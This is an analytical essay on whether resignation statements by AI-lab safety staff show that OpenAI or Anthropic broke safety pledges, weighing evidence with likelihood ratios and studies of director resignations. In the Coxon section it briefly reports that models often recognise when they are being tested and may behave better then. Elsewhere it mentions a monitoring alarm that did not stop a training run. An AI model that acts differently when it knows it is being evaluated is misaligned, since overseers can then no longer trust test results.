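Lifeboat's *OpenAI’s AGI Czar Quits* (2024) preserves the headline of Futurism's article about Brundage, which describes him as "Saying the Company Isn't ready For What It's Building". This is true, since if no lab is ready then OpenAI isn't. But omitting the other labs makes a remark about the whole industry look like a charge against one firm. The body of the Futurism article includes them by quoting his sentence in full. However, it calls Brundage "unequivocal" and omits his distinction between being ready and being on track, which made his position highly equivocal.

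### Coxon on two companies and a race

Jacob Coxon's statements were much harsher than Brundage's, but they give an outsider less to check against a pledge. Coxon opened his September 2026 thread by announcing his resignation from Anthropic and saying he had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data, before the company trains it to act as an assistant. Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards AI that can improve itself and "gambling with our lives".

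Coxon's account of his career is a report, and the accusations are judgements. The next post is mostly prediction, since he writes that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He then makes the most interesting report in the thread, that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and that he has heard the same people express fear in private. As their colleague, he was in a good position to hear this. It is evidence that they are sincere when they talk about danger, rather than marketing their products. It isn't evidence that either company broke a promise, and it isn't strong evidence about the danger itself, because the people who are afraid could be wrong.

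Axios interviewed Coxon the day after the resignation, and a few questions clarified his judgement. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because he thought that pressure to race forces companies to "cut corners" or to leave out parts of their oversight of the models. His claim about corner-cutting at Anthropic is therefore a prediction.

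This is consistent with his thread, since someone can consider a company irresponsible for racing towards superhuman AI even if it fully follows its own safety policy. But it means nobody should cite Coxon as a witness to a breach at Anthropic.

His not having seen a compromise is also weak evidence that Anthropic kept its word. He told Axios that he had been there for only four months, and he worked on training models, not on testing them for danger or deciding what safeguards they needed. If the company had skipped a step in a risk assessment that summer, he might easily not have heard about it. He would be almost as likely to have seen no compromise if one had happened in another department as if none had happened.

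The four months also affect which pledge to choose, because Coxon must have joined Anthropic in about May 2026 and so never worked there while the old promise to pause was in force. He spent most of the three years at OpenAI, where someone in pretraining might have had some idea of how managers divided up the chips. It would be worth asking him about that, since "neither company is acting responsibly" doesn't show how the chips were divided.

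He also told Axios that models often know when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This is a report of something he was well placed to observe. It has some relevance to safety policies because they rely on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would otherwise. But a company can have this problem even if it runs every test it promised, on time, so his report is a reason to doubt the value of such a promise, not a reason to doubt that the company kept it.

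Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), an Associated Press story about him, appeared in Fortune on 10 September 2026 under a headline that said he had quit "in alarm at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". The article correctly divides the three years between two companies. The headline makes his time at Anthropic about nine times as long as it was, and it presents his judgement of the industry as a result of what he saw there. MPR News ran an AP story on the same resignation with an accurate headline, which said only that he had resigned "with warning about the dangers of AI development". Even the Axios interview had a headline that called him a whistleblower. Most people take that word to mean someone who exposes wrongdoing, but the article reports that he hadn't seen the kind of wrongdoing they would have in mind.

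In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a senior Anthropic researcher replied to the thread, saying Coxon was correct. The researcher was agreeing with a judgement, which is different from reporting a breach.

### Robinson on OpenAI's culture

David Robinson was much better placed than Coxon to notice a broken safety rule. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in Deccan Chronicle. He worked on the Preparedness Framework and the launch reports, so he knew both what the company had written down and what it did before a release. If he had written that OpenAI launched a particular model without a test that the framework required, that would have been strong evidence.

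His October 2026 Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", makes a different complaint, about what the company calls iterative deployment. This means releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Robinson calls it trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes passages in which he argues that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake doesn't lead to disaster.

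Robinson comes closest to an accusation when he says, in a sentence quoted by Reuters, that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". The phrase "that I believe is needed" shows that he is measuring the company against his own standard, which may be higher than what OpenAI promised.

He supports the judgement with reports from his own experience. He writes that in three and a half years he "never encountered a colleague" with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, although OpenAI may have employed such people without his meeting them. He also writes that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes to staffing and culture. Such hurry makes careless mistakes more likely. But the first report conflicts with the framework only if the framework required such hires, and the second only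 if the hurry led someone to skip a required step.

The most specific detail comes from 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of the essay. It describes a case in which OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down, and a person stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. An investigator could use a log to confirm the timing. To establish a breach, they would also have to find a rule that required OpenAI to stop the run sooner, and find out whether Robinson saw the incident or learned of it from others.

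Bot Mutiny's retelling also calls for care, because it mixes Robinson's points with its own commentary and treats his resignation as part of a collapse of OpenAI's safety staff. He resigned days after the company dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, its source for the essay, reported no connection between the two events.

Robinson's argument doesn't depend on OpenAI having broken any rule. He thinks the debate has to go beyond "specific rules or new laws" to the way people inside the companies work. As The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) puts it, the problem "isn't a missing rule". If he is right, OpenAI could fully comply with the framework he helped to write and still be dangerous. A critic who treats the essay as proof of non-compliance reduces a broad and serious argument to a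 claim Robinson didn't make.

The headlines mostly changed his meaning in a different way. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, wrote that he called for regulation, but his comparison with power plants was about how companies should run themselves. The mistake is understandable, because he also wrote that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, stayed closer to the essay by writing that labs "should run like nuclear plants".

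### What each statement offers as evidence of a breach

The strongest report for judging whether a company broke a pledge is the one that the speaker was best placed to make and that most closely matches the pledge's terms. This is often not the most quotable line in the statement.

| Statement | Strongest factual report | Pledge it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | His team was sometimes short of compute | OpenAI's 20% pledge, though he gives no amount and doesn't mention the pledge |
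| Brundage, October 2024 | He had told executives and the board about gaps in OpenAI's readiness | None, because he doesn't list the gaps and OpenAI had not promised to be ready by then |
| Coxon, September 2026 | People building AI express fear in private | None; he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors |
| Robinson, October 2026 | He and his colleagues were too busy with launches to consider big changes | None directly; the Preparedness Framework, if the hurry led OpenAI to skip a required step |

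## Allowing for who speaks out and who stays silent

Leike, Brundage, Coxon and Robinson all chose to publish something when they left, but many of their colleagues did not. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees when Brundage resigned, according to the newsletter Obsolete, and outsiders have heard from very few of them. Who gets heard depends on who leaves, who writes about it and whose text the press picks up, so those who speak out are not a fair sample of everyone who knows what happened. This selection effect can make a company look either worse or better than it is.

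### Why critics are easy to hear

People who are unhappy with an employer have more reason to leave than people who are content. Imagine a team of 20 in which ten think the company keeps its promises and ten think it doesn't. Five of the doubters resign and publicly explain why, while everyone else stays and says nothing in public. The public then reads five accusations and no defence, although the team was evenly split.

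Some of the reasons people leave also lead them to write publicly. Brundage accepted that a company may limit what its researchers publish, but said the constraints had "become too much" for him. Someone who leaves to publish freely will probably say more in public than a colleague who leaves for a shorter commute.

The press and social media also influence which departures get attention and how they are presented. On 15 May 2024, when Leike had posted little more than "I resigned", Fortune (2024) reproduced a post by the writer Rutger Bregman about "an exodus of safety researchers". The article therefore covered the departures before Leike had explained his. Its list of people who had recently left also included Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information. A dismissal may be evidence about the company, but it is different from a resignation in protest.

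Quiet changes get much less attention even when they matter more to a pledge. In April 2025 Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down weeks earlier as head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from its models. The news came out on his LinkedIn page, where he said he was now "an intern" on a healthcare team. OpenAI had moved his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, also without announcing it publicly. Neither move shows that the company broke a rule, but anyone checking whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework would want to talk to these two men at least as much as to people who wrote angrier posts.

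### Why silence is weak evidence that a company kept its word

People who say nothing may still have something to report. Contracts forbid some of them to speak. Others worry about their careers or their colleagues, and some still hope to change the company.

In his farewell message to OpenAI's staff, Brundage wrote that colleagues had told him they appreciated his willingness to raise concerns. He took the compliment to assume that speaking up "has big costs" and that only some people can do it. He thought they usually overestimated how much speaking up would hurt them. He may be right, but people who overestimate this will still keep quiet.

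Obsolete suggests another reason for muted criticism, which applies particularly to people who care about safety. Harsh criticism puts pressure on a company, but it also discourages careful people from working there. A leaver who thinks the culture can still improve might soften the criticism so that good recruits keep coming, while one who thinks it is beyond repair has no such reason to hold back. A mild statement could therefore come from someone with serious complaints. The newsletter offers this as a hypothesis about Brundage, with only indirect evidence, and accepts that he may have had few complaints.

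Many insiders also don't know whether their company has kept a given promise, so their silence is almost no evidence either way, however many of them stay silent. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or whether anyone had done it.

Resignations by company directors suggest how rarely disagreements reach the public record. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, found 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives between 2016 and 2024 in filings from the large American companies in the S&P 500. American rules require firms to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about operations, policies or practices. Firms attributed only four of the resignations, about 0.1%, to such a disagreement.

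Some of the rest involved disagreements that became public later. When the investor Peter Thiel left the board of Meta, the company's filing mentioned no dispute, but later reports described his frustration with its metaverse strategy. Companies write these filings, so the figure depends on what firms admit as well as what directors are willing to say. The sample also leaves out firms that had dropped out of the index, which may have had more trouble.

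The number of known disputes can also change because the disclosure rules change. According to Gerdes, in *Boardroom Brawls*, the finance researchers Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen looked at about 1,100 resignations in which the director had written a letter and found 181 that arose from a dispute. Until August 2004, a firm had to reveal a dispute only if the departing director described it in a letter and asked for publication. After that, the firm had to reveal it if an officer of the company knew the reason. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, report that over 42% of the cases in an earlier version of this sample, covering 1995 to 2006, fell in 2005 and 2006. Directors may have become more combative after the accounting scandals of those years, but the new rule must explain a good part of the increase.

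### What one critic among thirty is worth

A rough calculation shows how much a critic should change an outsider's mind. Suppose a company has kept its pledge, but each of its 30 safety staff still has a 5% chance of leaving with public criticism during the year, perhaps because they dislike its strategy or mistakenly think it broke its word. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them leaves this way is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so the chance that at least one does is about 79%.

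**chance of at least one critic = 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%**

So a company that keeps its word would have a public critic in about four years out of five. Someone watching three such companies would see at least one critic in 99% of years.

Larger numbers of critics are much harder to explain this way. The chance of exactly *k* critics is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 30, times 0.05ᵏ × 0.95³⁰⁻ᵏ. Adding these chances for every *k* from 5 to 30 gives a 1.6% chance of five or more critics.

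To get a likelihood ratio, an observer also needs the chance of seeing critics if the company broke the pledge. Suppose a breach would raise each person's chance of leaving and criticizing the company from 5% to 15%.

| Public critics | Chance if the company kept the pledge | Chance if it broke the pledge | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 79% | 99% | 1.3 |
| At least 2 | 45% | 95% | 2.1 |
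| At least 3 | 19% | 85% | 4.5 |
| At least 4 | 6% | 68% | 11 |
| At least 5 | 1.6% | 48% | 30 |

An observer who initially put the chance that the company broke its pledge at 20% should raise that estimate to about 24% on learning that there was at least one critic, and to about 88% on learning that there were at least five.

The table suits a reader who hears about critics in the news and doesn't know how many more there are. Someone who has checked all 30 people and found exactly one critic knows that the other 29 did not criticise the company. On the same numbers, the chance of finding exactly one critic is 34% if the company kept the pledge and 4% if it broke it. Dividing the second chance by the first gives a ratio of about 0.12, so a lone critic is evidence *against* a breach. With exactly three critics, the ratio is about 1.3, which slightly favours a breach.

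That result depends on people being fairly free to speak. Suppose fear cuts both chances to a fifth, so that each person has a 1% chance of becoming a public critic if the company kept the pledge and a 3% chance if it broke it. Hearing of at least one critic is then 2.3 times as likely if the company broke the pledge as if it kept it, up from 1.3 times. Hearing of none is 0.54 times as likely, compared with 0.04 times at the more outspoken company. So when people are afraid to speak out, a critic is stronger evidence of a broken pledge, and silence is much less reassuring.

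The most doubtful input is the assumption that a breach triples the rate. If the breach concerns a budget that only five people have seen, it won't make the other 25 more likely to complain. The 5% could also be too low, because a company that keeps this pledge may still annoy its safety staff for other reasons. If 15% of them would leave with criticism whether or not the company delivered the promised chips, five critics would not be evidence either way about whether it did.

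### When leavers influence one another

The calculation also assumes that each person decides alone, which colleagues on a small team rarely do. They talk to each other, follow respected managers and sometimes start companies together.

Suppose instead that the 30 people form six groups of five close friends, and that each group stays or leaves together. Each group has a 5% chance of leaving with criticism if the company kept the pledge and a 15% chance if it broke it. The average number of critics is the same as before, but the chance of at least five is now the chance that at least one group leaves. That is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, if the company kept the pledge, and about 62% if it broke it. The ratio for at least five critics falls from 30 to 2.4, because five critics now represent one decision. Real teams will be between these two extremes.

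Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures from OpenAI in 2024 had "not been like a coordinated thing" and that people were "individually giving up". This helps to rule out an organised walkout, but people who never discuss their plans can still react to the same event. Kokotajlo said his own concerns began before the board crisis of November 2023, and that the removal of three safety-focused directors "sealed the deal". If several colleagues left for the same reason, their departures are mainly evidence about the board, and are evidence about the 20% pledge only if the crisis also affected the compute budget.

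People also influence one another when they support a company. During that crisis, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, including Brundage, who was among the first to sign. Obsolete's author has spoken to at least one signatory who changed their mind after learning more. The signatures came within days from frightened staff at one company, so it would be a mistake to treat them as 700 separate judgements that Altman was trustworthy. Speaking of the people who stay, Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority's opinion and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view inside a company.

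### How many safety staff left OpenAI

Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate, the best-known count, implies that about 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff had left, or 47%. Goldman names ten people who left besides Kokotajlo. Sutskever and Leike left in May. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, left later, as did Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu.

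The estimate changed as people repeated it. Goldman's headline said "nearly half" and attributed the figure to a former researcher. A month later, Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo as saying that half of the company's "AI safety staff" had left. That was a larger group than the one he had counted, since OpenAI also employed people to work on the safety of its current models. In October, Fortune (2024) wrote that "it had become clear" that around half of the safety-focused staff had gone, presenting his estimate as established fact. Obsolete cited Fortune's August report for "more than half". Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* applied the numbers to the superalignment team, which supposedly had a "skeleton workforce of 16", although OpenAI had disbanded that team in May.

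Even the original 47% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people leave OpenAI anyway. Obsolete provides a crude comparison. Of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, only five were still there in October 2024. If they left at a steady rate, about a third of those remaining left each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about seven people in the first eight months of 2024, so Kokotajlo's 14 would be roughly double the usual number. The comparison is shaky because the 29 authors include people who left to found Anthropic, reportedly after a dispute about safety, and Obsolete may have counted some people twice. A count for one company also can't show whether safety staff were leaving OpenAI faster than they were leaving its competitors.

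Putting the 14 departures into the calculation for 30 staff would be a serious mistake, because the 5% was the chance of leaving *and* criticising the company in public. Many people leave without criticising it, as Schulman did when he went to work for Anthropic. Counting all 14 would give absurd odds of about one in 24 billion that 14 or more people would leave if the company had kept its pledge.

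The number of public critics was much smaller. Leike and Kokotajlo clearly qualify. William Saunders left earlier in 2024, and that August he and Kokotajlo wrote to a California senator that OpenAI's objections to an AI safety bill did "not seem in good faith". If these three had decided independently and nobody else had spoken, the ratio would be about 1.3. It would be higher if others had spoken too, and lower if the three had influenced one another. The joint letter suggests at least two of them did. Only Leike complained about compute. The number of critics therefore adds little to the case that OpenAI broke the 20% pledge. Leike's report of a shortage adds more, because he was in a position to know about it.

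### What directors' departures predict

No one can directly measure how well departures from AI companies predict broken pledges, because there are too few companies and their pledges are too hard to check. It is possible to measure something similar for company directors, since there have been thousands of departures and public records show what happened next.

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied independent directors at 2,282 American firms from 1999 to 2010 and found 7,154 departures. Independent directors are board members who are not employees and have no other close ties to the firm. Many of the departures were routine retirements. To separate these from the rest, the researchers built a statistical model of when directors leave, using their age, other jobs and attendance, and in one version also the firm's performance.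 They called a departure a surprise if the model had given the director more than a 75% chance of staying another year. About 30% of departures met this test.

They then checked whether one of four bad events followed within 12 months: a correction of the accounts because of irregularities, a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud, an acquisition that investors received badly, or an extreme fall in the share price. Across the sample, firms had at least one such event in 18.8% of years. The probability was 3.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher after a surprise departure, depending on the model version, but did not rise after an expected one.

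A rise from 18.8% to about 22% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.2, close to the 1.3 for at least one critic in the example with 30 staff. The match is partly luck, since the example's inputs were guesses. Still, in a real sample of thousands, an unexpected departure was a real but weak signal, and most firms that lost a director unexpectedly had no bad event in the following year.

The directors in this study seldom said that anything was wrong. The researchers examined 361 departure announcements from outside the financial crisis, and only two of the directors who left unexpectedly cited a disagreement with management. The rest mostly gave no reason or a personal one, such as having too many commitments. An unexpected but polite departure can therefore also be a warning, and an outsider who counts only public critics will miss it.

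Directors' public statements about why they resigned do add information. Dewally and Peck compared 52 publicly announced resignations between 1990 and 2003 with 52 quiet departures. About half of the directors who left publicly said they were busy, and their firms performed somewhat weakly but showed no sign of manipulated accounts. The other half criticised the firm or pointed to a conflict with it. Their firms had weaker boards, falling sales and profits, and accounting patterns suggesting that managers had inflated earnings. Many of these critics had financial expertise or had served on the audit committee, so they were well placed to notice problems. With only about 26 critics, the study can't give a precise ratio, but it supports taking a specific complaint from a well-placed person more seriously than a departure alone.

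Agrawal and Chen's 181 disputes fit this pattern. Share prices fell when the disputes became public, Gerdes reports, and the firms were more likely than others to face removal from their stock exchange within a year. But these firms had already been doing badly, so investors may have learned from the resignations partly what they could have read in the accounts. Fahlenbrach and colleagues note that the 181 resignations came from only 80 firms, an average of more than two per firm, which suggests that directors who leave over a dispute often do so together or one after another.

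Several surprise departures at once are a worse sign than one. Gocek (2017), summarizing the published version of the Fahlenbrach paper, notes that such clusters were rare among directors but pointed to a decline in the firm's later performance. This finding supports the basic lesson of the 30-person example, though directors on the same board influence one another at least as much as researchers on the same team do.

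### Complaints inside a company point the other way

A large number of complaints is not always a bad sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports, mostly from employees, to the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 American companies. Firms with more reports later had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller.

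*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports a modest link between more use of internal hotlines and fewer lawsuits, using figures from an earlier draft that covered just over 900 firms. Firms with hotline use one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 6.9% fewer over three years. Stubben and Welch suggest that every firm has problems, and that firms with busy hotlines hear about them early enough to fix them. The data can't prove this, because well-run firms may be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding lawsuits. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 0.7% concerned accounting.

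Complaints made outside the company seem to be a worse sign than internal ones. NAVEX, the hotline provider that supplied Stubben and Welch's data, cites research by Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal in which whistleblowing to outsiders preceded more lawsuits and worse performance. NAVEX benefits if people believe internal reports are healthy, but the contrast makes sense, because an employee who gets a problem fixed has less reason to take it to a newspaper.

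A departure statement is an external complaint, so the hotline result is no reason to dismiss it. The result matters more for news about disputes inside an AI company. If reporters learn that safety researchers sent managers 50 objections to a product launch, the company could have been careless, or it could have encouraged people to object. Similarly, a company with few objections may be one where staff have stopped raising them. How managers responded to the objections would be far more informative than the number.

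### How far these findings apply to AI companies

A company director sees the accounts and votes on major decisions but may know little about any one laboratory. The head of an AI safety team knows that team's resources in detail but may know little about the rest of the company. The researcher's departure could therefore be more informative than a director's about whether the company broke a narrow pledge on those resources, but it is probably less informative about whether the company as a whole is in trouble.

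Directors also have a particular reason to leave before bad news breaks, since directors of a disgraced firm can lose other board seats. Safety researchers may leave because they disagree with a company's whole approach to AGI, even if it has kept every promise.

The idea of a surprise departure does apply to AI researchers. A researcher changing jobs after three years in an industry with high turnover is not unusual. Leike left ten months into a four-year project that he had helped announce and was leading. That is much harder to explain as routine, and it would have been worth asking why he left even if he had posted only "I resigned".

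Departures can also cause the trouble they seem to predict. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested for this by studying directors who died in office, since these directors did not leave because of anything they knew about the firm. They found no clear increase in bad events overall after these deaths and concluded that directors mostly leave because they see trouble coming. However, the test used only 124 deaths, and the researchers could not rule out that losing a director contributed to extreme falls in the share price.

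The loss of a few people could easily affect whether an AI company keeps a safety pledge. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team after both its leaders left. If alignment research then received less compute, the resignations may have been part of the reason, so a shortfall after May 2024 would not show that Leike was describing a breach when he left.

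## Allowing for grievance, rivalry and money

A departing critic can be bitter, work for a competitor and want attention, and still make an accurate complaint, so these motives alone are not enough to dismiss it. An outsider needs to know whether the motive would make the critic more likely to make the complaint *if it were false*.

Take the employee who says that managers cancelled the inspectors' spring visit, and suppose the same managers had just refused this employee a promotion. The anger might make the employee readier to speak up about real events, or readier to make things up. With invented numbers, the likelihood ratio for a cancellation looks like this:

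| The employee is | Chance of saying it if managers cancelled | Chance of saying it if they didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Angry, and readier to speak up | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Angry, and readier to make things up | 80% | 40% | 2 |

If anger makes a researcher twice as likely to report a cancellation, whether or not one happened, the report is exactly as strong evidence as it would be from a contented colleague. It loses most of that value if anger leads the researcher to invent claims, though it still slightly supports a cancellation. Proving that a critic is angry doesn't show which effect the anger had.

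### Lies, exaggerations and honest mistakes

A motive can lead people to lie, to make a real event sound bigger or more frequent than it was, or to be sincerely wrong. For example, a team leader who expects unfair treatment may remember every refused request and forget the ones that managers approved. Sincere error is probably more common than lying among people who resign on principle. It is also harder to detect, because the speaker will pass any test of honesty.

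Grievance, rivalry and money distort people's judgements more easily than they distort reports that others can check. When Leike wrote that the superalignment team was sometimes short of compute, about 25 people on the team and several executives would have known whether it was true. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team that its requests for extra GPUs had failed, and that the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was among those involved in the decisions. A false claim would have been risky with so many people able to contradict it. Leike also wrote "sometimes", a word that someone trying to exaggerate would probably have left out.

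Leike's line about "shiny products" carried no such risk, because no budget record could refute it. A resentful but honest person could easily go from thinking "they weigh safety differently from me" to saying "safety has taken a back seat". A reader who thinks Leike was bitter should therefore discount that line a good deal and the sentence about compute much less.

### How the board crisis affected Leike's team

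The best case for calling Leike a biased witness starts in November 2023. Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, voted as a member of OpenAI's board to fire Altman and told Altman the news. After the staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" taking part, and gave up his board seat when Altman returned. Kahn reports that Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI, although he did not formally leave until the following May. According to Kahn's sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about its compute.

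Leike therefore spent almost six months running a team whose patron had tried to remove the chief executive. A sceptic can say that he belonged to the losing side and resented the winners. But losing Sutskever could also have cost the team chips, either because executives no longer trusted it or because nobody could argue its case in the quarterly budget. Both accounts predict a frustrated team leader who complains about compute. Leike's remark that the team had been struggling "over the past few months" also fits both. (One of Kahn's sources said the shortage began before the crisis, which could then have made it worse but not started it.)

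People who dismiss Leike as bitter overlook the possibility that he was bitter because the chips never came. Suppose a team leader has an 80% chance of becoming bitter if the team is short of chips and a 40% chance if it isn't, since there are other things to be angry about. Suppose also that a bitter team leader has a 70% chance of complaining publicly about chips if the shortage is real and a 35% chance if it isn't. The complaint alone then favours a shortage by 2 to 1. The bitterness favours it by another 2 to 1, and the two together by 4 to 1:

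(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.35) = 0.56 ÷ 0.14 = 4

A reader who discounts the complaint because Leike was bitter, without asking what made him bitter, stops at a ratio of 2. That would be correct if the failed removal of Altman would have embittered Leike just as much even with plenty of chips. In either case, the ratio measures evidence of a chip shortage, not of a breach of the 20% pledge.

Evidence from before the quarrel would help most. Later resentment can't have influenced a request for chips that Leike sent in September 2023, or an executive's written refusal from that October. Colleagues with no loyalty to Sutskever would also be useful witnesses, particularly any who had supported Altman.

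### Leaving for a rival

Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after publishing his thread. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers and researchers, so he soon had an interest in Anthropic looking like the more responsible company. He may already have had that interest when he wrote the thread, depending on when he began discussing the job, so the date of the offer would be more informative than the date of the move.

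One would also expect the move if his complaint was true. Only a few companies have enough chips for large-scale alignment research, and a researcher who can't get them from one will probably try another.

Joining the competition doesn't reliably turn people into critics, either. Sutskever co-founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, the month after he left, and Schulman went to Anthropic that August. Neither attacked OpenAI when he left, and Sutskever praised it. Three people are too few to support a general rule, and a founder may have commercial reasons to stay polite. But if rivalry were enough to explain Leike's thread, it would be hard to explain why the other two left without attacking OpenAI.

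Readers can check whether a departing researcher's statement promotes a competitor. Leike's thread did not recommend another company, and it ended by urging OpenAI's staff to improve the culture, so it was probably not meant to help a competitor. If he had written that OpenAI underfunded safety research while Anthropic funded it properly, readers would have had good reason to discount it. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic have a more lasting conflict of interest. Their company presents itself as unusually careful, so they benefit whenever people think OpenAI is careless.

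### What Coxon gave up

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, quotes him as saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He was answering the suspicion that people at AI companies talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful. His thread had already denied that the fear was "a marketing stunt".

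This is a good answer as far as Anthropic is concerned. But Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, and if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies generally, he could still profit from it. However, he had just told an enormous audience that OpenAI was irresponsible, which would not obviously raise its share price. The equity probably gave him little reason to write the thread, but it does give him a financial interest in the industry.

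Economists and biologists have a theory about when a sacrifice makes someone believable. König, Richter and Isak, in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees’ complaints*, trace it to Michael Spence's work in economics in 1973 and Amotz Zahavi's in biology in 1975. It covers situations in which one side knows something the other doesn't and their interests only partly overlap. Anyone can claim to be sincere. A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for someone who was pretending, and it separates the two groups when

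**gain to a pretender < cost of the signal < gain to a sincere person**

If the shares were worth $300,000, a researcher who didn't believe the warning would not give them up for fame they valued at $50,000. But they would if they expected the fame to bring in $1 million, so in that case giving up the shares wouldn't show that they believed the warning.

The timing of Coxon's departure is more persuasive than the amount he gave up. Someone feigning concern could have waited two months, collected the shares and published the same thread to much the same audience. Leaving early suggests that he thought the matter was urgent or could not stand to stay, though he might also have disliked the job for ordinary reasons. He also got some publicity in return for giving up the shares, since Axios based a headline on it.

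Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably with their shares already vested. These researchers may be just as sincere, but their departures show it less clearly. Daniel Kokotajlo sent a signal like Coxon's when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which put equity he had already earned at risk.

A costly signal is evidence that a departing researcher is sincere, but sincerity is only one of the four conditions for showing a breach. In the earlier example, where each condition had a 90% chance of holding, being certain of sincerity raises the chance that all four hold from about 66% to only about 73%.

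People who give up a lot of money for a cause may even be more likely to make sincere mistakes. They tend to have strong convictions, and someone convinced that AI companies are reckless may see recklessness in an ambiguous decision. In any case, Coxon did not claim a breach, so his sacrifice does not support such a claim.

### What critics gain by speaking

Public critics usually have something to gain. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios published its interview. Such fame can lead to speaking invitations, book contracts and jobs at organisations that campaign on AI. Ideology can be a stronger motive than any of these. A person who thinks AI might kill everyone could decide that overstating one company's faults is justified if it leads to better regulation.

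These rewards go mainly to alarming judgements and predictions. A wish for attention is therefore least likely to explain the dull, specific sentences in a statement, such as a report that an executive turned down a request for GPUs in February. Those sentences are also usually the easiest to compare with a pledge.

Statements that weaken the speaker's own case also deserve extra weight. Coxon admitted that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, and he told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly". Both statements made his story less dramatic, so someone who only wanted attention would have had little reason to make them.

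Current employees have motives too, including salary, unvested shares and friendships at work. These usually favour defending the company, so criticism from a current employee can be stronger evidence than the same criticism from a competitor. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's thread and, Stanciuc reports, added that the company had no plan yet. This is strong evidence that worry about the technology is sincere inside the company. It would be stronger if it came from an employee of a firm that discouraged such talk, since Anthropic's leaders have themselves warned about AI for years.

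### Why people understate their reasons for leaving

Research on ordinary resignations suggests that people more often soften their complaints than exaggerate them, at least when speaking to the employer. Campion (1991), in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, compared a university's personnel files with questionnaires its former employees answered 3 to 15 months after leaving. In 278 cases he also had answers from their supervisors. The percentages below are shares of all the reasons given in each source.

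| Reason for leaving | Personnel files | Former employees, later |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay or a career opportunity | 30.7% | 24.1% |
| Personal factors | 11.3% | 3.0% |
| Lack of promotion | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| Dissatisfaction with working conditions | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Dissatisfaction with supervision | 0.4% | 9.5% |

Bad supervision appears once in the files, while the former employees mentioned it about 44 times. Part of the gap arises because supervisors filled in the forms. They had to choose a single reason and add an explanation if it was an awkward one, such as poor supervision. But even when Campion asked supervisors separately and let them give several reasons, they blamed supervision in only 0.3% of their answers. An employer's account of why someone left therefore needs as much checking as the leaver's.

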